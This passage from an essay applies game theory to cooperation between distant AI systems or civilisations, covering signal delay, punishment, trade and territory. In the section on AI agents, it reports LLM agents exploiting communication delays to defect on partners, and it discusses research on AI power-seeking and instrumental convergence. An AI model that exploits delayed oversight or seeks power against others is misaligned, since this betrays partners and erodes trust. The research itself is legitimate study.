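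Uncertain delivery times can prevent common knowledge even if every message arrives. Suppose that a signal takes either 4.2 years or 4.2 years and a day, because a relay sometimes holds it overnight. A sends B an undated message and must wait 4.2 years and a day to be sure that B has it. B does not know whether the message came early or late, so it must wait a day after receiving it to be sure that A is sure. A must then wait a further day, because it does not know when B's wait began. In an example with two computers, Halpern and Moses show that each further step of "A knows that B knows" takes another interval as long as the uncertainty in delivery time. Common knowledge requires infinitely many such steps, so A and B would never reach it, even though the delivery time is uncertain by only a day.

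Dating the message solves this if A and B have a common clock. Both then know that the message must have arrived by 4.2 years and a day after the date written on it, and at that moment its contents become common knowledge. If there is no limit on how late a message can be, a date does not help, and the result is the same as when messages can be lost.

A long delay does not prevent agreement if its length is known exactly. Suppose every message from A to B takes exactly 4.2 years, none is ever lost, and both nodes know this and know that the other knows it. In year 0, A sends an instruction to change frequency in year 10. The instruction becomes common knowledge in year 4.2 without any reply, so both nodes can change frequency at the same moment. Halpern and Moses make the same point about their computers, which fail to agree because they are uncertain about the timing, not because signals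 take time.

This holds for nodes that have already agreed to follow such instructions. If B can refuse, A must wait for an answer, which arrives in year 8.4, still in time for the change in year 10.

Calculating the delay takes care because stars move and moving clocks run at different rates. If two stars are drifting apart at 20 kilometres a second, the one-way delay between them grows by about 35 minutes a year. Messerschmitt, Morrison and colleagues (2023) show in *Timing relationships and resulting communications challenges in relativistic travel* how a sender who knows both parties' movements can calculate when a message will arrive by the receiver's clock. A traveller could time a birthday greeting to reach a fast spaceship at eight in the morning on the right day. An unplanned change of course would make the calculation wrong, so nodes that stay near their stars have an advantage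 over nodes in flight.

Halpern and Moses prove that no new fact can strictly become common knowledge if there is any uncertainty about timing, and real clocks always have some. This is also true of people in the same room, who can still make plans. Most plans need only a weaker condition, in which everyone learns a fact and acts on it within a known interval. Two nodes whose clocks might disagree by a second could still plan to change frequency within about a second of each other. Vidal and colleagues mention that pulsars, dead stars that send out very regular pulses, could serve as a time standard for the whole Galaxy.

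Members of a lineage also have the advantage that they can settle many things before they leave, whereas strangers must start with signals that may not arrive. Halpern and Moses note that people can have common knowledge by belonging to a community, as licensed drivers do about red lights, and that designers can put the same information into every machine before it joins a network. A thousand probes that left Earth with the same calendar of meetings could keep to it for as long as they and their clocks stayed reliable, even if no message got through.

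### Whether one set of norms could cover the Galaxy

With exact timing, two nodes that already know each other can agree, but a norm for the whole Galaxy would also have to reach civilisations that do not yet exist. In a 2016 simulation, Forgan tested whether light from an older civilisation could arrive before a younger one emerged. He simulated civilisations in a ring 6 to 10 kiloparsecs (about 20,000 to 33,000 light years) from the centre of the Galaxy, where he assumed conditions suited life, and drew their arrival dates and lifetimes from bell curves.

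In Forgan's simulation, the oldest civilisation founded the first group. Each later civilisation joined if it was connected to the founder and both survived long enough to communicate. The oldest civilisation left over then founded a second group, and so on until every civilisation belonged to one. A single group would be a "Galactic Club", and several would be "Galactic Cliques". Forgan ran each setting 30 times and averaged the results.

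Cliques were the usual result. When civilisations lasted about 100,000 years and their arrival dates had a standard deviation of a million years, the average number of groups fell to about three once there were more than 1,000 civilisations. With a standard deviation of 100 million years, each civilisation was alone in its group until there were more than 300 of them. Longer lifetimes made a Club possible, but the paper is inconsistent about how long. It gives 250,000 years in its results, more than a million in its conclusions and several million in its abstract, so the general pattern is more reliable than any of these figures.

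Forgan considers it unlikely that, in a Galaxy billions of years old, civilisations would appear within the few million years of each other needed for a Club unless something synchronised them. Some astronomers have suggested that huge stellar explosions might do this by repeatedly sterilising planets, but each explosion would affect only a region a few kiloparsecs across, not the whole ring.

T. W. Hair reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2011. Forgan, who reviewed the argument that year, reports that in Hair's model the first civilisation could be alone for up to 300 million years. Light could cross the Galaxy 3,000 times in that period, so the first civilisation would be ready to influence the second, which could then pass the norms on to later ones. When Forgan ran the same model 10,000 times, the longest gap between the first and second civilisations was about 2 billion years,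 but cultural transmission still broke down repeatedly among later civilisations.

Widely spaced arrivals help in Hair's account, where the first civilisation never dies and a long gap gives it a head start. They hurt in Forgan's, where a civilisation that lasts 100,000 years dies before anyone is there to listen.

Forgan concludes that even one ancient, long-lived civilisation could not unite the Galaxy, but his test allows an exception. No two points in his ring are more than about 65,000 light years apart, so a civilisation that appeared more than 65,000 years before all the others, and outlived them, would be connected to every one of them, forming a single group. Forgan looked for the effect of an ancient civilisation by giving lifetimes a low average and a wide spread, which makes a few long lifetimes likely but does not ensure that the first civilisation has one. A society of machines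 might last long enough to do this, but it would also have to teach the same norms for hundreds of millions of years, and the newcomers would have to accept them.

The simulation may also count too many cliques, because it compares newcomers only with a clique's founder. Suppose a founder teaches its norms to a second civilisation and dies out, and the second then teaches them to a third. Forgan's procedure would count the third as the founder of a new clique, even though it had inherited the first founder's norms.

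The model also leaves out later negotiation. Forgan expects cliques that meet to have very different views, and notes that a clique's norms may change as it admits new members. Distance would limit bargaining, since two cliques 30,000 light years apart could complete only four exchanges in 250,000 years. Envoys could help here too, if each clique trusted them to make decisions that it would not hear about for 30,000 years.

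Once the nodes had accepted a common source of rules, they could change a rule in two ways. The source could set a date for the change, late enough for the news to reach everyone first. From the centre of a galaxy 100,000 light years wide, it would have to give at least 50,000 years' notice. Or each node could adopt the new rule when it heard of it. Different parts of the Galaxy would then follow different rules for tens of thousands of years, but two nodes ten light years apart would hear the news at most ten years apart, and could keep both rules in use until both had heard. Either method works only if the nodes follow the rule voluntarily, because any punishment for breaking it would arrive late.

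## What delay does to the keeping of promises

Punishment can deter even if it arrives late. The two relay-keepers can keep their agreement if each expects the other to withdraw for good in response to cheating. Distance weakens this threat, because a cheat keeps making extra gains until the response arrives. In a simple case, we can use algebra to find the greatest distance at which the threat still deters cheating.

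### How far apart partners can be

Suppose A and B run relays for each other and the payoffs are now yearly: 3 for each node while both cooperate, 5 for a node that cheats alone, and 1 for each once both have stopped cooperating. A starts cheating today. B finds out after the one-way delay and stops cooperating at once, but the effect takes just as long to reach A. A therefore gets 5 a year for the round-trip delay, D years, and 1 a year after that.

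At a discount rate of r, a payoff t years away counts for exp(−rt) of its full value, where exp(−rt) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power −rt. A payoff of 3 a year for ever is then worth 3/r today. Unpunished cheating would be worth 5/r, but from year D onwards A gets 4 a year less, which takes off 4 exp(−rD)/r. A has no reason to cheat if

3/r ≥ 5/r − 4 exp(−rD)/r

which simplifies to

exp(−rD) ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2, or D ≤ 0.693/r

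The round trip must therefore take no longer than a future gain takes to lose half its value. At a discount rate of 1% a year, that is 69 years, so the partners can be up to about 35 light years apart. At 0.001% a year, they can be up to about 35,000 light years apart, roughly a third of the width of the Galaxy.

| Separation | Round-trip delay | Highest discount rate that allows cooperation | Shortest average relationship that allows it |
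|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 light years | 8.4 years | 8% a year | 12 years |
| 100 light years | 200 years | 0.35% a year | 290 years |
| 2,000 light years | 4,000 years | 0.017% a year | 5,800 years |
| 100,000 light years | 200,000 years | 0.00035% a year | 290,000 years |

The last column applies to nodes that discount the future only because the relationship might end. In one of Bracewell's two cases, societies 100 light years apart last 5 million years on average. If they die out at random, a relationship between two of them lasts about 2.5 million years, far longer than the required 290. In the other, societies 2,000 light years apart last 500 years, so a relationship lasts about 250 years, far short of the required 5,800.

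Nobody knows how patient a long-lived AI would be, and thinking fast could make it much less patient. A mind that ran 1,000 times faster than a human one and discounted the future by 1% per experienced year would have a discount rate of about 1,000% per calendar year. It could rely on this kind of threat only with partners less than 13 light-days away. But between Earth and Mars, the condition fails only if a gain loses half its value within 44 minutes.

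### Windfalls, undetected cheating and forgiveness

The calculation assumes that payoffs are steady, that the partner always notices cheating, and that the punishment never ends. Each assumption affects the distance.

Suppose two partners are 4.2 light years apart and the discount rate is 1% a year. If A cheats, it gains 2 a year for 8.4 years, worth about 16 today, and then loses 2 a year forever, worth about 184. The threat therefore easily deters cheating. But cheating might also bring a windfall, such as control of a star that both nodes had promised to leave alone. A would do better to cheat if the windfall were worth more than the difference of 168, which equals 56 years of payoffs from cooperation. So a promise that holds for centuries over small matters can fail the first time cheating offers something very valuable.

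Cheating may also go unnoticed. If there is only a chance q that B ever finds out, and B otherwise keeps cooperating, the condition becomes

exp(−rD) ≥ 1/(2q)

When q is three in four, the limit at a 1% discount rate falls from 35 light years to 20. When q is one in two, A gains by cheating whatever the distance. Good telescopes and honest witnesses, which make cheating easier to detect, may therefore matter as much as a low discount rate.

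B might also see cheating where there was none, which makes the effect of delay less obvious. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) compares three changes to a partnership: a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions, and a shorter lag before the partners receive accumulated information. If the partners observe each other perfectly, all three changes have the same effect. If they observe each other imperfectly and the interest rate is already low, lowering it further still helps cooperation, but the other two changes make cooperation harder. This is because partners who judge a long record all at once can make fewer mistakes than partners who react to every doubtful signal.

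This does not make distance itself an advantage. In that model, information from several periods arrives together, whereas doubtful signals from another star arrive late but still one at a time. Nodes would have to choose to wait and judge the signals in batches, which they could also do if they were close together.

Permanent punishment is dangerous if partners make mistakes, because one false alarm ends the relationship. B could instead withdraw for a limited time, after which both go back to cooperating. At a discount rate of 1%, a withdrawal of about nine years is enough to deter a partner 4.2 light years away, but deterring one 30 light years away takes a withdrawal of about 173 years. Even if nodes hardly discount the future, the punishment has to last at least as long as the round trip, because the cheat collects extra gains for that long before the punishment arrives. A harsher punishment,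 such as war, could be shorter. Nodes that have another reason to cooperate would not need the threat.

### Waiting before responding

If signals take varying times to arrive, neither node knows what the other has seen, and each can misread the other's response. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) proposes that the players wait to respond until both have almost certainly received the relevant signals.

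They do this by dividing the game into threads. Suppose that two nodes at neighbouring stars choose once a year whether to cooperate, and that the other's response to each choice is sure to reach them within nine years. They run ten threads. Their choices in year 0 affect only their choices in years 10, 20, 30 and so on, and their choices in year 1 affect only those in years 11, 21, 31 and so on. Each thread then works like a game without delay, with rounds ten years apart.

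If a gain next year is worth δ (delta) times as much as the same gain this year, with δ slightly below 1, then delay reduces the value of future cooperation. A lag of at most K rounds requires K + 1 threads, so the next round of each thread counts for δ to the power K + 1. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, cooperation can hold if this number is at least one half. When δ is 0.99, ten threads give δ¹⁰ ≈ 0.90, well above that threshold. The longest lag at which cooperation can hold is then 67 years, almost the same as the limit of 69 years for steady payoffs.

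Fudenberg and colleagues prove that if sufficiently patient players can sustain a result without a lag, even more patient players can sustain it with one. So a delay of known maximum length does not rule out cooperation in principle, though a given pair of nodes may not be patient enough for it. The players also need to know which round each signal is about. In one of the paper's examples, two distant friends send each other gifts, and the postmarks provide this information. Nodes could date their messages for the same purpose.

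The proof becomes much harder if a signal can take any length of time or never arrive. Fudenberg and colleagues extend the result to two players who see each other's actions almost perfectly whenever a signal arrives. They also extend it to players with poorer information who can talk after every round, but there they assume messages arrive at once, or at least much sooner than observations. That may be reasonable on Earth, where people can take longer to interpret evidence than to read a letter, but between stars a message travels no faster than the light that carries the evidence.

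### Many meeting places

Two lineages that had spread through the same region might deal with each other at a hundred stars, so cheating at one star would put their dealings at the others at risk. *Distributed Games* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 1999) analyses a situation like this on the Internet. Two players each send one software agent to each of n locations. The two agents at each location play a single prisoner's dilemma, and the locations take turns in a random order. After each game, the agents who played it can broadcast a message to all the others.

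In the strategy Monderer and Tennenholtz propose, an agent that sees cheating broadcasts an alarm, and every agent that has received an alarm defects. Otherwise the agents stay silent and cooperate. Because of this silence, an agent that has heard nothing cannot tell whether its game is the first or the last. If the agents reported every game, those at the last location would know they were last, and cooperation would unravel from there.

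Let b be the payoff for defecting alone, c the payoff for mutual cooperation and a the payoff for mutual defection. Without delay, everyone can cooperate in equilibrium if

b ≤ c + (c − a) × (n − 1)/2

A system that cheats gains b − c once, then loses c − a at every later location. Because the order is random, an average of half the other locations are still to come, so the expected loss grows with the number of locations. With b = 5, c = 3 and a = 1, three locations are enough for the expected loss to match the gain.

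Mordo, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Cooperation Under Network-Constrained Communication*, added delay. Their agents pass alarms along the links of a network, and τ (tau) is the number of rounds that an alarm needs to get between the two locations that are furthest apart. They prove that full cooperation is possible in equilibrium if

b ≤ c + (c − a) × (n − τ)(n − τ − 1) / [(2n − τ)(τ + 1)]

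With 100 locations, c = 3 and a = 1, the condition gives these limits:

| Delay τ | Largest payoff for cheating at which cooperation holds | Does a payoff of 5 pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 rounds | 102 | Yes |
| 10 rounds | 10.7 | Yes |
| 50 rounds | 3.64 | No |

Delay weakens promises because a cheat can defect at up to τ + 1 locations before the alarm catches up, where τ is the delay in rounds, and the other side then has fewer locations left at which to punish it. If the cheating starts late enough, the last game ends before the alarm arrives. With a payoff of 5 for cheating, promises hold for delays of up to 28 rounds. They don't hold for any cheating payoff once the delay reaches 99 rounds.

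For large networks, only the ratio of τ to n matters. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the condition holds if an alarm can cross the network in less than about 29% of the total time the games take. If the two lineages had one of their 100 meetings each year, the condition would still hold if an alarm took 28 years. If they met daily, the meetings would end after 100 days, before an alarm from another star could arrive. Frequent meetings help only if they continue for much longer than the delay.

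The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so cooperation might survive somewhat longer delays. It assumes that every alarm takes as long to arrive as the slowest one, although alarms would reach nearby locations much sooner.

Mordo and colleagues also point out that networks with a few highly connected hubs, like many on the web, keep τ small as they grow. Hubs help less in space. They reduce the number of links a message has to cross, but most of the delay between stars comes from distance, and a detour through a hub is never shorter than the direct route.

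Close neighbours may be more useful than distant ones for sustaining cooperation. *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games* (Kinateder, 2009) studies groups in which some players see each other's moves later than others. In one three-player game, each player gets 3 a round if all cooperate. A lone defector gets 4, two defectors get 2 each, and everyone gets 1 if all three defect. If all the players see every move at once, cooperation holds as long as the next round counts for at least a third as much as the present one. If two of the players see each other's moves a round late, the next round has to count for at least 0.414 as much.

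The requirement hardly rises after that. It stays below one half however long the longest delay in the group is, provided that at least one other player sees each move immediately. That player stops cooperating in the next round, which takes away most of the defector's extra gain long before the distant players find out. A node might therefore keep its promises to partners thousands of light years away because its neighbours would punish it for breaking them. This depends on the neighbours caring enough to do so, and on their cooperation being worth as much to the defector as it is in Kinateder's game.

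*Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) surveys the difficulties of punishment by a whole group. Each member of a large society sees only a small part of what goes on, and a few may behave irrationally whatever the others do. If every node that heard of cheating stopped cooperating with everyone, a single faulty node could end cooperation throughout the network. Wolitzky argues that communities with even a little uncertainty about their members need to aim their sanctions at the culprit, and that this takes a great deal of information and communication. Sanctions would at least be harder to escape than in an online marketplace, where a seller with a bad rating may be able to leave and come back under another name. A node can hardly do this if everyone knows which star it is at.

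### Human players

Experiments with people support the idea that slow responses make cooperation harder. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) had students play 60-second prisoner's dilemmas, with a new anonymous partner each time. In one version, the players could switch between cooperating and defecting whenever they liked and saw each other's switches almost instantly. In another, they could respond only after each of eight equal steps, and in a third, they made one choice for the whole minute.

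The median rate of mutual cooperation was 89% when players could switch freely, 25% when they had eight steps and zero when they had a single choice. Players who could switch freely usually responded to a defection in about 0.6 seconds, so defecting gained almost nothing. Offering to cooperate also risked little, because a player could withdraw the offer at once if the partner did not join in. Of the pairs that did not start out cooperating, 95% eventually did, typically within three seconds.

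Friedman and Oprea then varied the number of steps from 2 to 60. Cooperation never got started with two or four steps, and with 60 it came close to the rate for free switching. In between, it fell almost in a straight line as the forced delay grew. They had predicted this with a formula for players who cooperate at first, stop at some point near the end, and do not mind missing a small gain. For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it gives

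rate of cooperation = 1 − 3.5 × (response delay ÷ length of the game)

By this formula, cooperation disappears by the time the delay reaches 28% of the game. This is close to the 29% in the theorem for many meeting places, although the two models differ in most other ways. In both, cooperation depends on the delay as a share of the whole relationship.

The players also rarely punished a defection permanently. When a player defected with more than ten seconds left, the pair went back to cooperating in 85% of cases, usually because the defector resumed cooperating first. An AI system 50 light years away could be just as forgiving, but each attempt to restore cooperation would take a century for the round trip.

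Knowing when the game would end reduced cooperation less than theory suggests, and most pairs cooperated until the last few seconds. *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2011) found the same high rates, and also compared games with a known end to games that could stop at any moment. Cooperation rates were similar in games of about 60 seconds, but in games of about 20 seconds people cooperated more when they knew the end. With practice, they waited until closer to the end to defect. This seems to depend on fast responses, because in experiments with about ten slower rounds, practice usually makes people defect more near the end. Distant nodes with a fixed closing date would be more like the players in the slow games, since nobody could punish anything done within one round-trip delay of that date.

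### AI agents

*Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026) reports a similar experiment with AI agents running on the language models GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Two agents played a 60-second prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each could change its choice every second, but a change took effect, and became visible to the other agent, only after a fixed delay. The researchers tested delays from 0 to 20 seconds and ran ten games at each.

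The researchers told the agents about the delay without suggesting that they could exploit it, and gave them one goal, to maximise their own reward. At each step, the agent received a record of both players' changes over the previous 15 seconds. It then wrote down what it inferred about the other's character, predicted the results of cooperating and of defecting, and chose. The researchers also gave both agents the same personality, with the highest possible scores for agreeableness and neuroticism and the lowest for conscientiousness.

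With both models, the rate of mutual cooperation in the last 20 seconds of the game was highest with no delay, fell substantially at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20 seconds. Mutual defection hardly changed. Most of the difference came from exploitation, in which one agent defects while the other cooperates. Exploitation became more common at moderate delays and less common again at longer ones.

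Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the curve to two opposing effects. A delay puts off retaliation, which makes defecting more attractive. In one game with a 5-second delay, an agent wrote of its opponent, "They didn't retaliate against my defection, which indicates patience", and chose to defect. But the agents also tended to copy each other's last move, so one defection could set off a chain of exploitation and revenge. A long delay slowed each step, and the agreeable agents often went back to cooperating soon after a defection, so fewer chains developed.

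To check this explanation, the researchers wrote a simple program that copies its opponent's last move 80% or 90% of the time and otherwise defects with a probability that increases with the delay. Its results, averaged over 500 games, formed much the same U-shape. This shows that the two effects could be enough to cause the curve, but not that they caused it in the language models.

The recovery at long delays may be partly due to the design of the game. With a delay of 20 seconds, a defection chosen at the start takes effect after 20 seconds, the retaliation after 40, and any response to that retaliation only as the game ends. This leaves no time for a long cycle of retaliation, whereas partners with thousands of years ahead of them would have time for many rounds. The 15-second record may also contribute, because at the longest delay an agent's own defection had dropped out of the record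 before the retaliation appeared, so the agent could not see the two together.

For these reasons, we cannot conclude that very distant nodes would cooperate more than moderately distant ones. The experiment does show that some AI agents notice a delay and exploit it without prompting. But a reward at the end of the minute was worth as much to them as one at the start, so the games did not test discounting, on which the limit of 35 light years depends. A minute is also too short for an agent's values to drift, for its builders to replace it or for its partner to die out. Agents with less agreeable personalities might have produced a different curve.

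Language models may not respond to the prospect of future rounds as the theory requires. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) cites two earlier experiments in which the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 took little or no account of how likely a game was to continue. An agent like that could be cooperative or hostile by habit, but the delay condition would not predict its behaviour, because the condition depends on how much the agent values future rounds.

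Later experiments have varied what AI agents can see of each other, rather than how long messages take. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, had ten copies of a small language model play six kinds of game for 20 rounds each, and controlled how many of the others' past moves each copy could see. More information helped, or did no harm, in games where an agent's own interest roughly matched the group's. In a game where each agent could contribute to a common fund or leave that to the others, the group did best when nobody could see what any particular member had done. Being able to see cheating supports cooperation only if those who see it punish the cheat, and these agents tended to copy the cheat instead. Giving agents the information early rather than late in the game made no statistically reliable difference.

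Anwar and Georgalos studied promises in games between people and GPT-5.2. Their 234 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with an 80% chance of another round after each one, and some could chat with their partner. People cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds without chat, 84% with one conversation before the game, and 85% with a conversation before every round. The AI nearly always began by cooperating and rarely defected first, which left little to renegotiate. If partners that predictable could settle their terms before they moved apart, they might lose little by being unable to talk regularly afterwards.

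The participants kept almost all of their promises to cooperate, but when a partner defected, they carried out their threats of punishment only about half the time. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, those odds would not deter a cheat that knew them, however close its partner was, if it expected to keep profiting whenever it escaped punishment. After a defection, GPT-5.2 kept up its punishment for longer than the people it played with did.

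## Shared interests as a motive

The threat of losing future payoffs is one reason to keep a promise. AIs with the same or compatible goals may not need that threat, because cheating might gain them nothing. But two AIs' goals can conflict even when they describe them in the same words.

| Relation | A's goal | B's goal | If B gets what it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Life survives on a certain planet | Life survives on that planet | A gets what it wants too |
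| Compatible | To study black holes | To preserve the oceans of its home planet | A neither gains nor loses |
| Complementary | A map of the stars near B | A map of the stars near A | A can get its own map in exchange |
| Alike but rival | As many resources as possible for A | As many resources as possible for B | A has less |

Both rivals would say they want "as many resources as possible for me", but their interests conflict because "me" refers to a different AI in each case. Bostrom makes the same point about superintelligences that each want high reward for themselves. They would gain little from a newcomer that also wanted high reward for itself, and would prefer one that wanted them to have the reward.

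Identical and rival goals would lead A to act differently if it could give B a star without using any other resources. If their goals are identical, A will hand over the star whenever B can make better use of it, but if they are rivals, A will keep it even if A has little use for it.

Identical goals also remove the prisoner's dilemma. If both relay-keepers care only about their total payoff, each values mutual cooperation at 6, defection by only one of them at 5, and mutual defection at 2. Each then does better by cooperating whatever the other does, so neither has to watch the other. They can still fail to coordinate, as the copies did when they all chose the same star.

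Rival AIs may have little to fight over if their goals are easy to satisfy. Bostrom observes that people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. Two AIs with similar preferences could both have enough. An AI that valued the hundredth galaxy as much as the first would be indifferent between the two offers, and would always have a use for its neighbour's share.

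### Whether advanced agents would want the same things

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that intelligent agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones. An agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it survives, keeps its goals unchanged and has plenty of resources. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use matter from other star systems to build defences for that planet.

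If this "instrumental convergence" is real, AIs of independent origin would share the goals of surviving and acquiring resources, but that would not make them partners. They could all pursue survival until one threatened another, and they would compete for resources wherever they could reach the same star. Bostrom mentions that an agent might win the trust of trading partners by making it one of its final goals to keep its agreements, and letting others check that it had done so. A distant partner could perhaps check by examining a copy of the agent.

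Bostrom also limits the claim, noting that a late starter may find that others have taken everything within reach, and that the presence of other superintelligences complicates the reasoning "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend".

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent need not pursue everything that is useful to it, and can pursue something useful without going to extremes. Money would help him achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Likewise, an AI might leave its neighbour's star alone even if it had a use for it.

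Thorstad supports this by pointing to the moral understanding of current language models. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. That is weak evidence about an AI from another civilisation, which would not have learned from human writing. An AI might also understand a moral rule without wanting to follow it. Bostrom argued in 2012 that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

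*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) studies the question with a mathematical model in which an agent has randomly chosen preferences. A position is more powerful if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of gambles between them. Under several precise versions of this definition, a random agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position. But many positions cannot be ranked by power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and one position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another position lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that wants to avoid a single outcome and likes the others equally should take the first position, which guarantees a good result. An agent that wants only one outcome should take the second, which gives it a 1 in 4 chance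 instead of 1 in 9.

Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may predict little about agents in a world of many powers, where seeking more power is risky. An AI with no neighbours is closer to the first case, and one surrounded by equals is closer to the second.

Agents can sometimes have power without competing for it. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that each has complete power over the toppings. When agents want different things and will not give way, each can get its way only if the others cannot stop it. Distance helps because a node can do little to interfere with what another does at home many light years away. Conflict is more likely over the unclaimed stars between them.

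### Exchanging knowledge

Knowledge is promising to exchange because a node that sends a copy keeps the original. *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions* (2019) assumes that a good share of alien societies value some kind of data, and notes that stories and songs are the oldest intangible goods in human history.

Delay reduces the gain from sharing work. Suppose two nodes want to solve the same two problems, each of which takes 100 years of work. A node working alone needs 200 years. If the nodes are 4.2 light years apart and take one problem each, each has both answers after 104.2 years. If they are 100 light years apart, the second answer arrives after 200 years, so sharing saves no time. A mind that worked 1,000 times faster would solve each problem in about five weeks, so it would save time only with partners less than about five light-weeks away.

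Fast AIs in different star systems would have little reason to exchange results that either could work out alone. They could still exchange information that the other could not deduce, such as the history of a living planet or measurements of a nearby star. This information would keep much of its value for thousands of years.

Whether it is better to send an archive by signal or by probe depends on the archive's size. According to *Interstellar communication network*, a transmission that lasts more than about 250 years starts to take as long as fast interstellar travel. If it would last more than 100,000 years, it is better to send the data on a probe.

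One side can listen without sending anything back. If the sender would have sent the data anyway, it loses only the resources used to transmit. But listening without paying can ruin a sale, because a buyer cannot judge information before seeing it and has no need to pay afterwards. Two nodes could limit the loss by sending to each other continuously, each stopping if the other's stream stopped. A cheat would then receive data for only one round-trip delay without sending any.

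Between galaxies, even this exchange can become impossible. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, finds that if a civilisation spreads from galaxy to galaxy faster than about 26% of the speed of light, most of the region it finally occupies can never send a signal home, because the universe is expanding. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, point out that how much this matters depends on what the civilisation values. A civilisation that values shared knowledge gains much less by spreading far beyond its own cluster of galaxies, while losing contact does not matter to one that values happy lives or beautiful places wherever they are.

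### Trading goods and services

Raw materials are poorly suited to interstellar trade because accelerating one kilogram to a tenth of the speed of light takes about 125 million kilowatt-hours, even with a perfect engine, and the destination probably already has plenty of iron. Anders Sandberg made a similar argument in a talk that Foresight Institute's *Game Theory of Cooperating w. Extraterrestrial Intelligence & Future Civilizations* summarises, and he expected nodes to trade information or services instead.

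Interest adds a second cost, and *The Theory of Interstellar Trade* (Krugman 2010) shows how to calculate it. The economist Paul Krugman wrote the paper in 1978 and called it "a serious analysis of a ridiculous subject". Clocks on a fast ship run slow, so at 87% of the speed of light, a merchant might age 10 years on a voyage that takes 20 years by the clocks of both planets. If the merchant had left the money in a bond at home, it would have earned 20 years of interest. The cargo must earn at least as much, so Krugman's first theorem is that interest has to be calculated in planet time. His second is that competition between investors will equalise interest rates on the two planets, although no investor can act on both at once.

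Suppose that Earth trades with a planet called Trantor, that freight is free apart from interest, and that competition has removed all profit. Let the relative price be the price of Earth's goods divided by the price of Trantor's goods. For merchants based on Trantor, Krugman shows that

relative price on Trantor = relative price on Earth × (1 + r)²ᴺ

where r is the yearly interest rate and N is the length of the one-way voyage in years. The last factor is how many times dearer Earth's goods must be on Trantor for a merchant to break even. The table applies it to ships at a tenth of the speed of light and, by the same arithmetic, to information that nodes sell by signal.

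| Trade | Round trip | Factor at 1% interest | Factor at 0.1% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals over 4.2 light years | 8.4 years | 1.09 | 1.01 |
| Ships over 4.2 light years | 84 years | 2.3 | 1.09 |
| Signals over 100 light years | 200 years | 7.3 | 1.2 |
| Ships over 100 light years | 2,000 years | 440 million | 7.4 |

Very patient traders could overcome the cost of interest, though they would still have to pay for the fuel.

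Krugman assumes that investors can forecast prices perfectly, and the traders in his model honour their debts. For example, someone moving from Trantor to Earth could buy a bond before leaving and sell it on arrival to someone going the other way, who must trust a debtor on Trantor to pay decades later. A merchant who travels with the cargo can avoid this problem by swapping goods on the spot.

Services depend more on trust. A node might store a backup of its neighbour's archives or point a telescope where the neighbour asked. Delay would matter little for a backup meant to last a million years. But the storing node could take the payment and delete the backup, and the owner might not find out until it needed the backup.

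### Protection against shared dangers

Nodes could also warn each other of dangers. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013) calculates that even a million civilisations spread evenly through the Galaxy would be about 200 light years apart. Suppose node A sees a swarm of runaway self-copying machines leave its neighbourhood for node B, 200 light years away. If the swarm travels at a tenth of the speed of light, A's warning reaches B 1,800 years before the swarm. If it travels at 99% of the speed of light, the warning arrives only two years ahead. A message about an exploding star can't arrive before the star's radiation, so A can help only by predicting the explosion.

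Rescue is much harder than warning. A ship that left A at the same time and speed as the swarm would reach B with it, and a ship that left after receiving B's call for help would be centuries late. Nodes that want to help protect each other would do better to exchange forecasts, defensive designs and backups.

A node can free-ride by letting its neighbours watch for danger. The neighbours could send warnings by narrow beam only to nodes that share the work, but they would be safer warning everyone if the danger could grow by consuming an unprepared node. Some nodes may see their neighbours as the danger, and this fear could make them hide instead of cooperating.

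### Dividing territory

Two nodes, A and B, that both want the stars between them could race for them or agree on a border. Suppose each has 100 units of resources, the unclaimed region is worth another 100, and each gets a share of it in proportion to what it spends on the race. If they split the region peacefully, each ends with 150. If they race, the only equilibrium is for each to spend 25. Each still gets half the region but ends with 125, so together they have spent half of what the region is worth. If B kept a promise not to race, A could take the whole region by spending almost nothing.

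In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson describes what might happen if such a race went on for a very long time. He assumes that colonies make their own decisions, that their values vary, and that whoever reaches a star first keeps it. The fastest colonists then come to make up the front of the expansion. A colony at the front may grow enormously and launch huge numbers of ships, but on average only one ship survives to found another colony. If more survived, some colonists could grow a little less, move faster and take over the front.

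Hanson does not estimate how much of the Galaxy's resources the race would use, and his model leaves large amounts unused behind the front. A racer can also save only a limited amount of time by using more energy. Going from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times as much energy and saves 11 months on a journey of 100 light years. That could decide a close race, but over that distance no speed would make up for a two-year head start by a rival travelling at 99% of the speed of light.

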